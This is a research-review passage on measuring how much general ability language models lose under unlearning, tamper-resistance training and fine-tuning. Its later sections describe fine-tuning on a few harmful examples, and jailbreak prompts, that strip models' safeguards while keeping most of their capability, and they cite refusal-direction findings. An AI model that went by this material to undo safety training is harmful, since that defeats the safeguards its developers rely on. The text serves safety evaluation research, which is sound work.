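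A single token in the prompt can determine whether a model scores zero on a benchmark. Prompts for Llama models normally open with a special marker for the start of the text. With that marker, the second TAR version solved 0.0% of HumanEval, and without it 21.1%. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, it scored 0.2% with the marker and 24.9% without. The undamaged model solved about 55% of HumanEval either way. The TAR model's MT-Bench score, however, fell from 5.3 with the marker to 2.3 without it. Neither prompt format showed everything the model could do, and anyone who tested it only with the marker would have concluded that it could no longer program.

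### What zero correct answers can prove

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. If a model's true success rate is p, it gets all of them wrong with a probability of (1 − p)^1319. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{1319} \approx 0.2\%$$

This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero detected events don't prove a treatment harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for them. Models need the same caution, because the bound holds only for problems like the ones in the test, with the same prompt and the same marking. HumanEval has 164 problems, so zero correct would suggest a true rate below about 1.8%, yet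 the TAR model solved 21% once its prompt lacked the start marker. A score of zero on GSM8K also sets no limit on how well a model translates or summarises.

Zero also defeats the usual error bar. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n questions is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

When a is zero, the standard error is also zero, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends using a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead. For zero out of 1,319, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is 0.29%, close to the estimate from the rule of three.

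A small test can show that a model has lost much of its capability, but not that it has lost all of it. At 25% accuracy, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points for 200 questions and 0.37 for 14,000, roughly the size of the MMLU test set. A score of 31% is about two standard errors above chance on the small test and 16 on the large one. With 200 questions, the retained share of 15% from the earlier example could be anything from zero to about 31%, even if the original score of 65% were exact.

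These formulas assume that the questions are unrelated. Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test where many questions share a passage. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong and the shared difficulty cancels out. This suits before-and-after tests, but it should help less as a model's accuracy nears chance, because its answers then depend little on question difficulty.

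### Inability, refusal, wrong format and early stopping

A wrong answer in a results file may come from a model that can't do the task, or from one that refused, answered in an unexpected form or stopped too soon. The causes call for different checks:

| Cause | What the output looks like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A readable statement that the model won't answer | Count refusals separately; compare option probabilities, which need no written reply |
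| Wrong format | An answer in an unexpected place or wording | Include solved examples in the prompt; have a person or another model find the answer |
| Early stopping | A blank reply or a few words | Block the token that ends the reply for a while, or supply the first words of the answer |
| Inability | A readable wrong answer under every prompt and marking method | Try several prompts and several samples |

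Grading a model's full replies instead of its option probabilities can change the score considerably. TAR was meant to make the model fail a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and the first version did score about 25% by option probability. Qi and colleagues then put the questions in Llama's chat format and had either people or GPT-4o pick out the answer from the whole reply. Accuracy rose above 45%, even though replies without a clear answer still counted as wrong. Here the written replies showed more knowledge than the letter probabilities did, whereas on GSM8K the writing had failed. A model may be capable of more than either method shows.

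Sampling several answers to each question helps when a model's output has become erratic. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten. This is useful only when guessing is unlikely to produce the answer. On a four-option question, a guesser has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) therefore requires a correct answer on every attempt. On a five-option question, a guesser would get ten in a row right about once in ten million tries. That calculation assumes independent guesses, so the evaluator should shuffle the options between attempts. Otherwise, a model that always picks "A" could answer about a quarter of a four-option test correctly every time without knowing any of the answers.

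### Answers rated by a judge

MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and another language model rates the replies. It includes tasks with no single right answer, and a competent judge model should give gibberish a low mark. A loss of substance is harder to detect when the replies are still fluent.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, measured how much quality loss a judge can miss. They gave chat models 40 questions, with and without a trivial restriction such as a ban on commas. When GPT-4o-mini rated replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, the restrictions lowered the average rating by 3.5%. When it compared restricted and unrestricted replies side by side, the drop was 23.4%, so the single ratings showed only about 15% of the loss. For a ban on bullet points, the single ratings showed no loss, while the side-by-side comparison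 showed a drop of 12.9%. Ten human raters who compared replies from the same model side by side found a drop of 27%.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues explain that each sentence in a restricted reply was usually accurate and well formed, so a judge who saw only that reply had no reason to mark it down. Some of the gap between the two figures probably arises because they measure slightly different things. The single ratings combine four qualities, while the direct comparison measures comprehensiveness, which the restrictions harmed most.

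The prompts caused this loss, since the models' weights did not change. When Llama answered freely and then rewrote its reply under the restriction, the reply kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when Llama had to follow the restriction from the start. The experiment did not test fine-tuning, but if a few training steps made a model's answers shorter and vaguer, ratings of single replies could miss most of the change in the same way, so a judge should compare the damaged model's replies with those of the original.

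### Scores along the whole run

Testing a model only before and after training leaves out everything in between. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, score models at intervals during harmful fine-tuning. A model that holds out for 400 steps before it collapses is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, they argue, even if both end up in the same state. They summarise a run with the tamper resistance integral:

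$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt, \qquad C = \frac{a_{\text{MMLU}} + a_{\text{TruthfulQA}} + a_{\text{ARC}}}{3}$$

C is capability, the mean accuracy on three benchmarks. S is safety, defined as one minus the accuracy on a test of hazardous biology. T is the length of the run. The published values are all below 1, so time is evidently measured as a fraction of the run. Multiplying S and C at each moment prevents a model from earning credit for being safe and capable at different times. If a model were perfectly safe but useless for the first half of the run, and fully capable but unsafe for the second, the integral would be zero, but the product of average safety and average capability would be 0.25.

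Dahlgren and Muhamed trained eleven models for 500 steps at a learning rate of 2e-5, with eight examples per step. They measured performance at the start and not again until step 100, so their results don't show what happened in the first few steps. Performance did not fall steadily, and models sometimes recovered temporarily, so a single measurement at the end could have been unrepresentative. Some of these fluctuations may be noise, because with 100 questions per benchmark, the standard error of C is between 2.5 and 3 points for most of the scores.

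Averaging hides differences between benchmarks and changes over time. A capability score of 50% can mean 50% on every benchmark, or 75%, 50% and 25%, with one ability gone. A model that scores 60% for the first half of the run and 25% for the second gets the same average as one that scores 42.5% throughout. The measure also doesn't correct for chance, which matters most for the most damaged models.

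The TAR model's capability averaged 0.144 over the run and its safety averaged 0.917, whereas random guessing would give roughly 0.25 and 0.75. Both values suggest that the marking program couldn't read some of the replies, because an unreadable reply counts as a failure on the capability tests and as a success on the safety test. When Qi and colleagues scored the same released version by option probability, it got 55% on MMLU, though they hadn't fine-tuned it further. Dahlgren and Muhamed give the TAR model's TRI as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another. Both are below the score for random guessing, which is about 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19. Llama 3.2 1B, which has no special defence, scored 0.194, almost the same as guessing.

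### A minimal test panel

To measure few-step damage, researchers should run a panel of benchmarks on the original model and again after 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 steps. Perplexity takes little enough compute to record at every step. Researchers should give each written test in at least two prompt formats and keep the raw output, since a score of zero is hard to interpret without it.

| Part | How to run it | What it adds |
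|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on ordinary text | On text unrelated to the training data, with the median loss as well as the mean | The step at which predictions start to change |
| MMLU, all 14,000 questions | By letter and by answer text, with the options in several orders, as a retained share | Knowledge that survives even if the model can't write |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | With solved examples for GSM8K and several samples per problem for both | The ability to carry a task through many tokens |
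| 80 or more open-ended questions | Side by side with the original model's replies | Loss of detail and usefulness in fluent answers |
| A count of garbled, blank, looping and refusing replies | On the output of all the written tests | Whether a low score reflects ability or broken output |

If there is time for only two benchmarks, the most useful pair is MMLU, scored by option probability, and GSM8K. If GSM8K falls to zero while MMLU holds, the model has probably lost the ability to write out an answer but kept much of its knowledge. If MMLU also falls to chance, more tests of this kind are unlikely to show what remains, and the next step is to train the model briefly and measure how fast the scores recover.

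## How much ability is lost when a model is trained to fail?

Experiments that increase a model's loss have produced gibberish after 60 or 70 steps and slightly better conversation after 15 or fewer. Most of these experiments come from unlearning research, where the damage was accidental, so few researchers measured it on a broad set of tests.

### The TOFU collapse

The gibberish came from Llama-2-7B-chat after Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make it forget ten invented authors. These authors come from TOFU, an unlearning benchmark for which GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. With the same settings, including a peak learning rate of 1e-5, Zhang and colleagues also made the model forget two authors in 10 to 20 steps and twenty authors in 120 to 130 steps.

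In the ten-author run, the model's utility score fell to zero. Zhang and colleagues call the fall quick but don't say at which step it happened, and they tested this model only once per pass, or about every six steps. The learning rate was still rising during the first pass, and that pass accounts for only about a tenth of the run's total movement. The score therefore probably reached zero in a later pass, which fits Yin and colleagues' estimate of tens of steps.

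Utility combines three measurements on each of three sets of questions, which cover invented authors the model should remember, real authors, and general facts about the world. One of the three is the probability of the correct answer per token, which is e^(−L) for an average loss of L. The others are the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and a comparison of the probabilities of true and false answers. The score is the harmonic mean of all nine values:

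$$U = \frac{9}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{s_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{s_9}}$$

If eight values are 0.7 and the ninth is 0.01, U is 0.08. A loss of 10 per token on one set of questions gives a probability of about 0.00005, which lowers U to 0.0004 even if the other eight values are still 0.7. The general-knowledge questions are better evidence of a general failure than U. They have nothing to do with the invented authors, yet the model's predictions on them moved rapidly away from the original model's, and then its answers turned into gibberish.

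The ruined model also did poorly on a test of forgetting. Zhang and colleagues compared each unlearned model with one never trained on the authors it was meant to forget, using a statistical test of how the two models score true and false answers. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. With ten or twenty authors to forget, gradient ascent never reached that value. The p-value rose for a while and then fell to almost zero. A collapsed model is easy to tell apart from one never trained on an author because it can't write a fluent wrong answer, and the untrained model still can.

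Zhang and colleagues trained a model to forget two authors and tested it after every step. Forgetting was best at the sixth step and then got drastically worse, whether or not they also trained the model on the data to keep. Six steps at this learning rate can change a weight by only about 0.00006. Stopping early would avoid most of this decline, but they found that the best step to stop at varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

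### A gentler loss on the same task

Negative preference optimization, the bounded alternative to gradient ascent, slows the damage on TOFU but doesn't prevent it. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) ran it for ten passes of six steps each on the ten-author task, and utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. Zhang and colleagues had described the method as stable, but they reported a plateau in how well the model forgot, and utility can fall steadily during such a plateau.

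Zhou and colleagues suspected that the method did harm because it made whole answers less likely, including ordinary words such as "the" and "is". They had ChatGPT mark the words that carried the unwanted facts, such as an author's city of birth, and applied the unlearning loss only to those. Utility still fell by 74%, to about 0.2, and the loss on the unmarked words also rose. Adding ordinary training on the unmarked words slowed the decline.

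Their explanation is that a model can make a word less likely either by lowering that word's logit or by raising the logits of other words, and raising the others distorts the model's predictions far more widely. They replaced the loss with one that acts only on the logit of the marked word, and kept the ordinary training on the rest. The model then kept most of its utility and still forgot roughly as well as before. Narrowing the list of unwanted words had evidently not been enough to confine the damage, because the original loss could still change the logits of all the other words.

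### Ten books, one after another

TOFU's utility score merges several abilities into one number, so it can't show which ability failed. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* reports abilities separately. The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on ten books from Project Gutenberg. They then removed the books one at a time, all ten from Llama and six from Mistral, and tested the model after each removal.

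These runs are longer and are useful here only for comparison. The researchers split each book into 200-token pieces and made one pass with two pieces per batch, training LoRA matrices rather than the full weights. A 100,000-word book has about 130,000 tokens, or 650 pieces, which takes about 325 steps if each batch produces one update. The learning rate was 1e-5 for the first five books with Llama and the first three with Mistral, and 1e-6 after that.

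The study compared several methods. Gradient ascent raised the loss on the book. Gradient Difference did the same but added two terms with half the weight. One trained the model to answer passages from the book with unrelated text, and the other kept its predictions on different books close to the original. The third method, task vectors, involves no ascent. It trains the model on the book in the normal way, measures how far each weight moved, and then moves the original weight the same distance in the opposite direction:

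$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - (\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

Llama's scores followed a different course under each method. MMLU scores are percentages, and MT-Bench ratings run from 1 to 10.

| Books removed | Gradient ascent: MMLU | MT-Bench | Gradient Difference: MMLU | MT-Bench | Task vectors: MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.2 | 8.2 | 66.2 | 8.2 | 66.2 | 8.2 |
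| 1 | 58.2 | 8.2 | 65.4 | 8.0 | 66.2 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 8.0 | 65.8 | 8.0 | 49.8 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 7.6 | 64.0 | 4.9 | 48.9 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 26.7 | 7.7 | 61.1 | 4.4 | 35.2 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 20.0 | 7.4 | 63.1 | 4.3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 7.4 | 60.8 | 4.5 | 0 | 3.9 |

After gradient ascent on five books, Llama kept 15% of its MMLU score above chance and 92% of its MT-Bench score above the minimum. With Gradient Difference, it kept 95% on MMLU and 55% on MT-Bench, so both tests were needed to detect both kinds of damage.

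The MMLU result under gradient ascent probably overstates the loss of knowledge. MT-Bench includes questions on maths, coding and reasoning, and a model that had lost 85% of what it needs for MMLU should struggle with them, even with a lenient judge. The final MMLU score of 20% is also below chance, so some answers were probably in a format the marking program didn't accept.

Gradient ascent barely achieved its purpose on Llama, and its side effect was larger than the intended one. After the first book, the overlap between the model's continuations and the book's real text had fallen only from 0.27 to 0.25, while the model's MMLU score had already dropped eight points.

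Gradient Difference damaged conversation, possibly because it includes a term that trains the model to reply with unrelated text. This would make conversation worse without affecting answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. The study did not test that term separately in Gradient Difference, but its own unlearning method includes a similar term, and general ability was slightly better when that term was left out.

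Two other methods did less harm to Llama. After ten books, negative preference optimization had lowered MMLU to 54.8% and MT-Bench to 8.0. The study's own method, which subtracts task vectors but changes only the weights with the largest gradients, left Llama at 60.2% and 8.0. General ability fell faster when this method changed all the weights.

### Which abilities go first?

Mistral lost its abilities in a different order. The table below also shows how well the model continues stories from books it was supposed to keep, measured by the overlap in single words between its continuation and the real one.

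| Method | Books removed | MMLU | MT-Bench | Story overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 60.3 | 6.6 | 0.12 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 | 60.4 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 60.5 | 3.9 | 0.03 |
| Gradient ascent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient Difference | 4 | 60.4 | 7.2 | 0.23 |
| Gradient Difference | 5 | 60.6 | 2.8 | 0.05 |
| Gradient Difference | 6 | 60.7 | 2.7 | 0.05 |
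| Task vectors | 4 | 55.8 | 6.5 | 0.19 |
| Task vectors | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Task vectors | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers date Mistral's collapse under gradient ascent to the first book. Its storytelling did collapse then, with overlap on unrelated books halving, but its MMLU score didn't change until the fourth. Mistral lost its writing and conversation before its MMLU score fell, whereas Llama's MMLU score collapsed under the same method and it could still hold a conversation. The order in which abilities fail evidently depends on both the model and the method, and no rule such as "reasoning goes first" fits these results. The scores come without error bars, so small differences between rounds mean little.

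Mistral's final scores of zero are below chance on MMLU and below the lowest possible rating on MT-Bench, so the model had presumably stopped producing output that could be scored. Its output could have been blank or garbled, or some of its calculations could have stopped giving valid numbers. Neither failure would prove that the model had lost its knowledge.

Llama's zero on MMLU is stranger because its MT-Bench rating at the time was 4.2. Its output also had almost no overlap with the text of any of the books. The 4.2 rating is hard to take at face value when the model failed both other tests so completely, and only the raw replies could show whether the MT-Bench judge or the other tests were misleading.

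Both Mistral under gradient ascent and Llama under task vectors reached zero after the researchers had cut the learning rate to a tenth. The lower rate might be harmless to an intact model, but earlier rounds had already damaged these two. Longer books also mean more training steps, and Mistral's fourth book was Samuel Pepys's long diary, so the number of books only roughly measures how much training each model had received.

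### One ordinary update

The fastest collapse took a single training step, which was meant to lower the loss. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) gave two unmodified chat models one ordinary update as a control for another experiment, using a batch of 32 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. They tried learning rates of 1e-5, 1e-4 and 1e-3.

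At a learning rate of 1e-3, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 degenerated so badly that Bakman and colleagues list no scores for it. At 1e-4, it answered 67% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 64% before the update. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the only other unmodified model in the comparison, did not degenerate at any of the three rates. At 1e-3, its trivia score fell from 59% to 58%.

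A gradient describes how the loss changes only near the current weights, so a long step can raise the loss even though every weight moved in the direction that should have lowered it. If the update used Adam, each weight moved by 0.001, which is about 6% of a typical weight's size and roughly three times as far as the whole TOFU run could move it. But Bakman and colleagues write the update as plain gradient descent, in which the distance also depends on the size of the gradient.

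This is the clearest evidence that one step can wreck a model, though it covers only one model and one batch. It also fits the copyright results, where Mistral's writing broke down much sooner than Llama's under the same training. The two experiments used different versions of Mistral and different sizes of Llama, so together they are only weak evidence that some model families are more fragile than others.

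### When a few steps of ascent help

Yoon, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Ascent Post-training Enhances Language Model Generalization*, used gradient ascent to improve models. They tested three of Meta's OPT models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. In each run, they raised the loss on one random 200-token passage for at most 15 steps, using Adam at a constant learning rate of 5e-5. They did 300 runs per model, 100 each on passages from computer code, general web text and text that models often memorise.

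They then tested the models, without further training, on four dialogue tasks and eight classification tasks. For dialogue, they measured the word overlap between each reply and a human reply with an F1 score, which penalizes both missing and extra words. For classification, they compared the probabilities the models gave to the answer options.

| Model | Dialogue F1, original | Dialogue F1, median run | Classification accuracy, original | Classification accuracy, median run |
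|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 11.8 | 12.3 | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| OPT-1.3B | 13.0 | 13.6 | 50.6% | 50.9% |
| OPT-2.7B | 13.5 | 14.1 | 51.8% | 51.7% |

Yoon and colleagues claim gains across all 12 tasks, but the medians show a gain only in dialogue. They warn on the page accompanying their code that the models with the best dialogue scores may do worse at classification. The largest classification gain was for OPT-350M on the harder ARC questions, from 12% to 19%. Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Both scores are below that, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the model understands science.

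The way they chose the stopping point also inflates the medians. For each run, they kept whichever of the 15 steps scored best on up to 320 validation examples per task. Picking the best of 15 noisy scores would produce an apparent gain even if the steps did nothing useful. The test results avoid this problem because they use fresh data, and on them the best model of each size gained between 0.5 and 1.1 points of F1, though each was selected from 300 runs.

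Human raters also judged the best 2.7B model's replies more coherent than the original model's in 43% of comparisons and less coherent in 17%, with the rest tied. The new replies were longer and less repetitive, the opposite of what happens when a model collapses. The original OPT models tended to give short, dull replies, so a small disturbance could improve them.

The stopping point explains better than step size why these models didn't collapse and the TOFU model did. Yoon and colleagues kept only the best step, and they found in preliminary tests that going past 15 steps mostly made the models worse. Zhang and colleagues trained for all ten passes. If Yoon and colleagues had reported only the final step of longer runs, they might have reported collapse too. A smaller step size can't explain the difference, because their learning rate was five times higher than the TOFU run's, and 15 steps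 at 5e-5 can move a weight by 0.00075, compared with about 0.0003 for the whole TOFU run.

The data probably mattered too. TOFU's unwanted text consists of questions and fluent English answers, the same form the model must then use to answer everything else. OPT was not specifically trained on the code collection, so raising the loss on code should disturb its English less. Code gave the highest median dialogue score at every model size. For the 2.7B model, though, the advantage was small (14.3 against 14.2 for web text), and the passage that worked best was an English text about Indian bamboo crafts.

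The tests also differ. TOFU's utility score includes the probability of each correct answer, so a rising loss directly lowers the score. Yoon and colleagues had the model always pick its most likely next token and stopped it after 32 tokens. The probabilities can then get much worse before the chosen words change, and errors have little time to accumulate in a short reply.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer or larger models, though two later papers come close. *Learning from the Undesirable* describes a way to fine-tune on small datasets. A copy of the model takes one gradient-ascent step, and training then keeps the original's internal activity close to the copy's. The aim is a model that such a step would barely change. The method uses ascent to help train the model, but only the copy takes the harmful step, so the paper can't confirm that ascent itself improves a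 model.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports large gains in maths, logic and coding after about ten steps on a single unlabelled example, in experiments that included a seven-billion-parameter model. The training raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, so moderate concentration of probability is not necessarily harmful. Gradient ascent has a similar side effect, through the squeezing that Ren and Sutherland described. The damage seems to begin when probability becomes too concentrated or shifts to the wrong tokens.

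### The experiments side by side

In the table, step counts marked with an asterisk are worked out from the amount of data and the batch size. Counts for the copyright runs assume a book of 100,000 words.

| Source and model | Training | Peak learning rate | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-chat | Gradient ascent on 40 question-answer pairs | 1e-5 | 10–20* | Forgetting best at step 6, then drastically worse |
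| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-chat | Gradient ascent on 200 pairs | 1e-5 | 60–70* | Utility zero; gibberish |
| Zhou and colleagues, TOFU model | Negative preference optimization on 200 pairs | – | 60 | Utility from 0.76 to 0.11 |
| *Avoiding Copyright Infringement*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gradient ascent, 10 books | 1e-5, later 1e-6 | About 325 per book* (comparison only) | MMLU from 66% to 20%; MT-Bench from 8.2 to 7.4 |
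| Same study and model | Gradient Difference, 10 books | 1e-5, later 1e-6 | About 325 per book* (comparison only) | MMLU from 66% to 61%; MT-Bench from 8.2 to 4.5 |
| Same study and model | Task vectors, 10 books | 1e-5, later 1e-6 | About 325 per book* (comparison only) | MMLU zero from the ninth book; MT-Bench 3.9 at the end |
| Same study, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Gradient ascent, 6 books | 1e-5, later 1e-6 | About 325 per book* (comparison only) | Story overlap halved after one book; every score zero from the fourth |
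| Bakman and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Ordinary update on 32 everyday examples | 1e-3 | 1 | Degenerate output |
| Bakman and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Ordinary update on 32 everyday examples | 1e-3 | 1 | Almost no change |
| Yoon and colleagues, OPT-350M to OPT-2.7B | Gradient ascent on one 200-token passage | 5e-5 | 1–15, best step kept | Dialogue slightly better; classification flat |

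## Does fine-tuning that removes safeguards also cost general ability?

Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards usually lowers its scores on general tests by a few points, and sometimes not at all. People who do this want useful answers, so they train the model to imitate fluent replies, and they avoid training settings that break it. A few adversarial steps are therefore not enough by themselves to destroy general ability, unless the developer built the model to fail under such training. Harsher settings can still ruin an ordinary model. Published results are a poor guide to how often that happens, because researchers choose which runs to report.

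### Ten training examples

*Attack via Overfitting* (2025) compares ten chat models before and after fine-tuning on ten examples. One pass through them takes one to ten steps, depending on the batch size, so even ten passes would stay within the few-step range. The table gives the scores of the five open-weight models. GSM8K and MMLU scores are percentages, and WritingBench rates written work.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | WritingBench |
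|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.4 → 19.6 | 51.3 → 52.4 | 7.1 → 6.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.8 → 70.6 | 71.6 → 69.8 | 8.2 → 7.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, "ds" version | 62.7 → 60.9 | 56.4 → 52.3 | 8.4 → 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.3 → 81.6 | 79.5 → 80.1 | 8.9 → 9.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.2 → 89.7 | 77.4 → 76.9 | 8.0 → 8.1 |

Every model kept at least 87% of its original score on both GSM8K and MMLU, so none came close to collapse. The paper concludes that the training has no significant effect on utility, but this slightly understates the effect on GSM8K. Eight of the ten models scored lower on that benchmark afterwards, and the average change was a loss of 2.1 points. GPT-4o-mini fell from 87.2% to 82.3%. If the researchers used all 1,319 problems, that drop is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

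### Twenty-one models and a limit on damage

The broadest comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, against nine kinds of tampering. Eight change the weights, some by training on harmful data and some by training on harmless text. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs.

For each combination of a model and a training method, software tried 40 settings to find the one that produced the most harmful answers. In the current version of the benchmark, learning rates range from 1e-6 to 1e-3, and runs last 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 steps, with 16 examples per step. At a constant learning rate, full fine-tuning could move a weight by at most 0.000016 with the lowest learning rate and fewest steps, and by at most about 1 with the highest learning rate and most steps, which is more than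 60 times the size of a typical weight. Only the 16-step and 64-step runs count as fine-tuning for a few steps, and Hossain and colleagues don't report how long the selected runs were.

Hossain and colleagues measure utility with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, so random guessing scores about 10%. The model sees five solved examples and writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its score depends on coherent writing as well as knowledge. They test the model only at the end of each run, whereas Dahlgren and Muhamed track its ability throughout training.

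In tests of 21 models, every model had at least one fine-tuning run that badly weakened its safeguards while lowering its MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. A model can evidently lose its safeguards without losing much general ability. The tests can't show whether fine-tuning sometimes causes general ability to collapse, because runs with larger drops were discarded and only the most harmful of the rest were reported.

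Hossain and colleagues also report what happened without the limit:

| Models and training | Choice of run | MMLU-Pro result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 models, eight training methods | Most harmful within the limit | No drop above 10%, by design |
| Six models, eight training methods | Limit not applied | Drop of at least 10% in 28 of 48 combinations |
| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning on harmful data | Most harmful | From 59% to 18% |
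| Llama-3-8B with a defence called ReFAT, full fine-tuning on harmful data | Most harmful | From 40% to 0% |

The second row comes from a comparison of utility tests. More than half of the combinations lost at least 10%, so the limit cannot have applied to them. The other 20 lost less than 10% even without the limit. Qwen3-8B kept only about 16% of its score above chance. Training on harmless text tended to reduce ability only slightly.

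The zero on MMLU-Pro comes from an earlier version of the benchmark that used 64 harmful examples. It is far below chance, so missing knowledge alone can't explain it. The software chose this run because its answers scored highly on a test that rewards specific and convincing replies, so the model could presumably still write and had not lost all its capabilities.

### How the choice of settings changes the answer

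Suppose a model scores 40% on MMLU-Pro and a researcher fine-tunes it with three settings. These numbers are invented:

| Setting | Harmfulness score | MMLU-Pro afterwards | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.60 | 39% | 1 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 34% | 6 |
| Harsh | 0.90 | 12% | 28 |

The reported loss depends on how researchers choose the fine-tuning setting. If they exclude settings with drops of more than ten points, they will report the medium setting and a loss of 6 points. If they choose by harmfulness alone, they will report the harsh setting and a loss of 28 points. Both results are correct, but neither gives the share of settings that ruin the model.

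Reporting only a run that stays within a limit on capability loss makes collapse look rarer than it is, because the other 39 runs may all have collapsed. Choosing the run by harmfulness alone can make collapse look more common than it would be among people who want a useful model, since they would reject collapsed runs. Counting collapses across all 40 trials wouldn't fully correct for this, because the trials are not a random sample. The search software uses earlier results to concentrate later trials near settings that produced harmful answers.

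The limit is also ambiguous. A drop of "10%" could mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the original score, and Hossain and colleagues' description fits both. In the example, a limit of a tenth would set the floor at 36%, and only the gentle setting would meet it. A limit of ten points would let a weak model that starts at 20% fall to chance.

Measurement error makes the reported losses look even smaller. Hossain and colleagues use only 140 questions, which gives a standard error of about four points for a score of 40%. With a floor of 30%, a run whose true score is 28% would pass about a third of the time. Runs that were lucky on the test are more likely to pass, so the true scores of the models that pass are probably a little lower than their measured scores.

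### Why knowledge tests can stay still

A model can reach a low loss on a narrow set of harmful answers without getting worse at predicting other text. The answers are mostly ordinary English, which the model can already write, and the gradient shrinks as the model learns them, whereas it grows under gradient ascent.

A multiple-choice score can also stay the same while the model's writing changes. For example, fine-tuning might make a model much more likely to begin its replies with "Sure" without changing how it ranks A, B, C and D. This change may still make its answers worse when it has to write them itself.

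Some evidence suggests that this fine-tuning affects refusal more than knowledge. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and recorded its internal activity. Refusal depends on a small group of directions in that activity, and the training disturbed them. The paper concludes that general forgetting alone doesn't adequately explain the change. However, this experiment measured refusal, so it is only indirect evidence that knowledge survives.

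### Which abilities still suffer?

Scores on tests that require long written answers are more likely to fall, as the GSM8K results after ten examples suggest. Hossain and colleagues found that in the 28 combinations where MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of coding, mathematics, conversation and instruction following also fell in at least 79% of cases. Scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, usually fell too, but by less. Scores on LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, showed no relation to MMLU-Pro scores.

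The pattern isn't stable enough to predict which ability will decline first. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which compared 16 fine-tuned copies of two Qwen3-4B models, changes in MMLU-Pro scores correlated strongly with changes in MBPP scores but only weakly with changes in mathematics scores, the reverse of the later result.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that prompts that get around safeguards without changing any weights barely affected knowledge recall in the most capable models but still impaired reasoning. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the loss in reasoning. In tests of Llama 3.1 70B, *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found no clear tendency for performance to drop more on harder mathematics problems, and two of the jailbreak methods did the most damage on GSM8K, the easiest set. Fine-tuning may have different effects because it changes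 the model itself.

Instruction following can weaken even when overall scores look good. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compares several fine-tuning methods by their average score on MMLU, GSM8K and two tests of reading and physical common sense. Most methods had almost no effect on the average. LoRA and QLoRA, a version of LoRA that uses less memory, scored somewhat lower, which the paper attributes to slightly weaker instruction following. An average of four tests could hide a serious failure on one of them.

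In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured knowledge separately from the quality of written replies. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on 51 harmful examples, scored knowledge by the probabilities the models assigned to answer options, and had another model rate answers to harmless open-ended questions. Fine-tuning preserved the quality of those open-ended answers less well than editing the weights directly, without training. Scoring option probabilities alone could have missed this loss.

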